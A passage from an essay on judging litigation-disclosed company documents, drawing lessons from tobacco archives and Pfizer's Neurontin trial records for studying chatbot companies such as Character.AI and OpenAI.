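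The plaintiffs have a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking. A protective order usually doesn't stop a company from publishing its own documents, so Meta could release any memo explaining why it refused parental controls. But it may have innocent reasons not to, since publication could expose junior employees, weaken its claim to keep related legal advice private, or give new material to the many other people suing it. Its silence counts against it a little, but doesn't show what such a memo contains or whether one exists.

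A company may withhold the worst documents and its opponents may omit the reassuring ones, but these choices don't cancel out. They leave a set of moderately alarming emails with little context, which could come from almost any large company.

### What tobacco and drug records have established

Health researchers have worked with this kind of evidence for decades. Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues (2014), in *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, found 361 studies, published up to April 2011, that used companies' internal documents. In 97% of the studies, the documents came from litigation. Tobacco companies were the subject of 90% of the studies, and drug companies were the subject of only 6%. Most of the studies were about how a company promoted or positioned its products, and only a fifth used numerical data from the company's own research.

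Lawsuits have made public more than 47 million pages of tobacco industry documents, according to *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a study of the groups cigarette companies used to coordinate their response to public-health campaigns. In 2006 a US federal judge drew on such records in ruling that the major cigarette makers had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. The records showed a pattern across many years and several companies, which was much more convincing than any one memo could have been.

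A large archive can also complicate a claim of deception. Philip Morris spent years denying in public that nicotine was addictive. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, its scientists studied addiction but consistently thought that social and psychological causes mattered at least as much as nicotine. A lawyer looking only for an admission about nicotine could easily have missed their views on those other causes.

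One way researchers correct for selection is to search the whole collection instead of relying on the documents that lawyers made famous. In snowball sampling, they start with a few names, then choose new search terms from the names and projects in the documents they find. The study of the cigarette companies' groups used this method to assemble about 1,000 documents. The results still depend on the starting terms and on whether anyone removed relevant papers.

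They also ask which records are missing and how the gap could affect the result. Because tobacco companies had destroyed documents, the same researchers thought they had probably underestimated the scale of those groups' activities. *“Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda” in China* had little material from British American Tobacco's Chinese subsidiary because the lawsuits had not named the subsidiary. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* reports few signs that companies kept fighting a 1992 ban on snus, a form of oral tobacco, but warns that the collection may be incomplete. Character.AI's public file may be incomplete too. It contains few internal warnings about teenagers, but the leading case settled before discovery ended.

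Researchers can also check internal documents against outside evidence. The researchers studying China compared the company's papers with newspapers, academic journals and legislation. For *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study*, researchers read about 500 documents on a study of secondhand smoke and then reanalysed its published data. When they separated the results by smoking policy, they reached different conclusions from those the industry had reported, so their case didn't rest only on what the emails suggested about anyone's motives.

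### One study of a drug company's trials

Research on Neurontin, an epilepsy drug, offers the best model for studying chatbot companies because it started with a list of trials rather than with striking emails. Consumers and health insurers had sued Pfizer, which had acquired the drug's original maker, Parke-Davis, over off-label uses, which regulators had not approved. In 2008 the plaintiffs' lawyers gave company documents to Kay Dickersin, a clinical trials specialist who was preparing an expert report for them.

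*Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* covers every trial revealed by Pfizer in discovery that the two companies had sponsored for four off-label uses: migraine, bipolar disorder and two kinds of pain. Pfizer agreed to waive confidentiality for the documents in Dickersin's report. She and her colleagues also used records that a public archive had received after an earlier whistleblower case, and examined the company's marketing assessments for each use.

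Before a drug trial begins, its protocol names a primary outcome, the main measure of whether the drug works. In a 2009 paper, Dickersin and three colleagues used trial records to check whether published reports kept to that outcome. They identified 20 trials, 12 of which had been published. In eight of the 12, the published primary outcome differed from the one in the protocol.

Changing a trial's main outcome after seeing the results can make a useless drug look effective. If the trial measures ten independent outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. A company can then present that one as the main result.

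According to Wieland and colleagues' summary of the research, trials that failed on their planned outcome were often never published in full, or were published with a new outcome that favoured the drug. Company memos described a "publication strategy" for spreading the results and influencing what the articles said. One changed outcome might be a mistake, but disorganisation can't easily explain repeated changes that favoured the drug, especially when memos describe a plan.

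Dickersin had worked for one side of the lawsuit, and her list was only as complete as Pfizer's disclosures. But she and her colleagues applied the same test to every trial on the list, so they couldn't pick only the worst ones.

Researchers could study chatbot launches in the same way. Each of OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o presumably produced test scores, testers' comments and a decision. The testers' doubts about the April update would mean little if they said that all five felt slightly off, but if they said it only about that one, the managers overrode a rare and specific warning.
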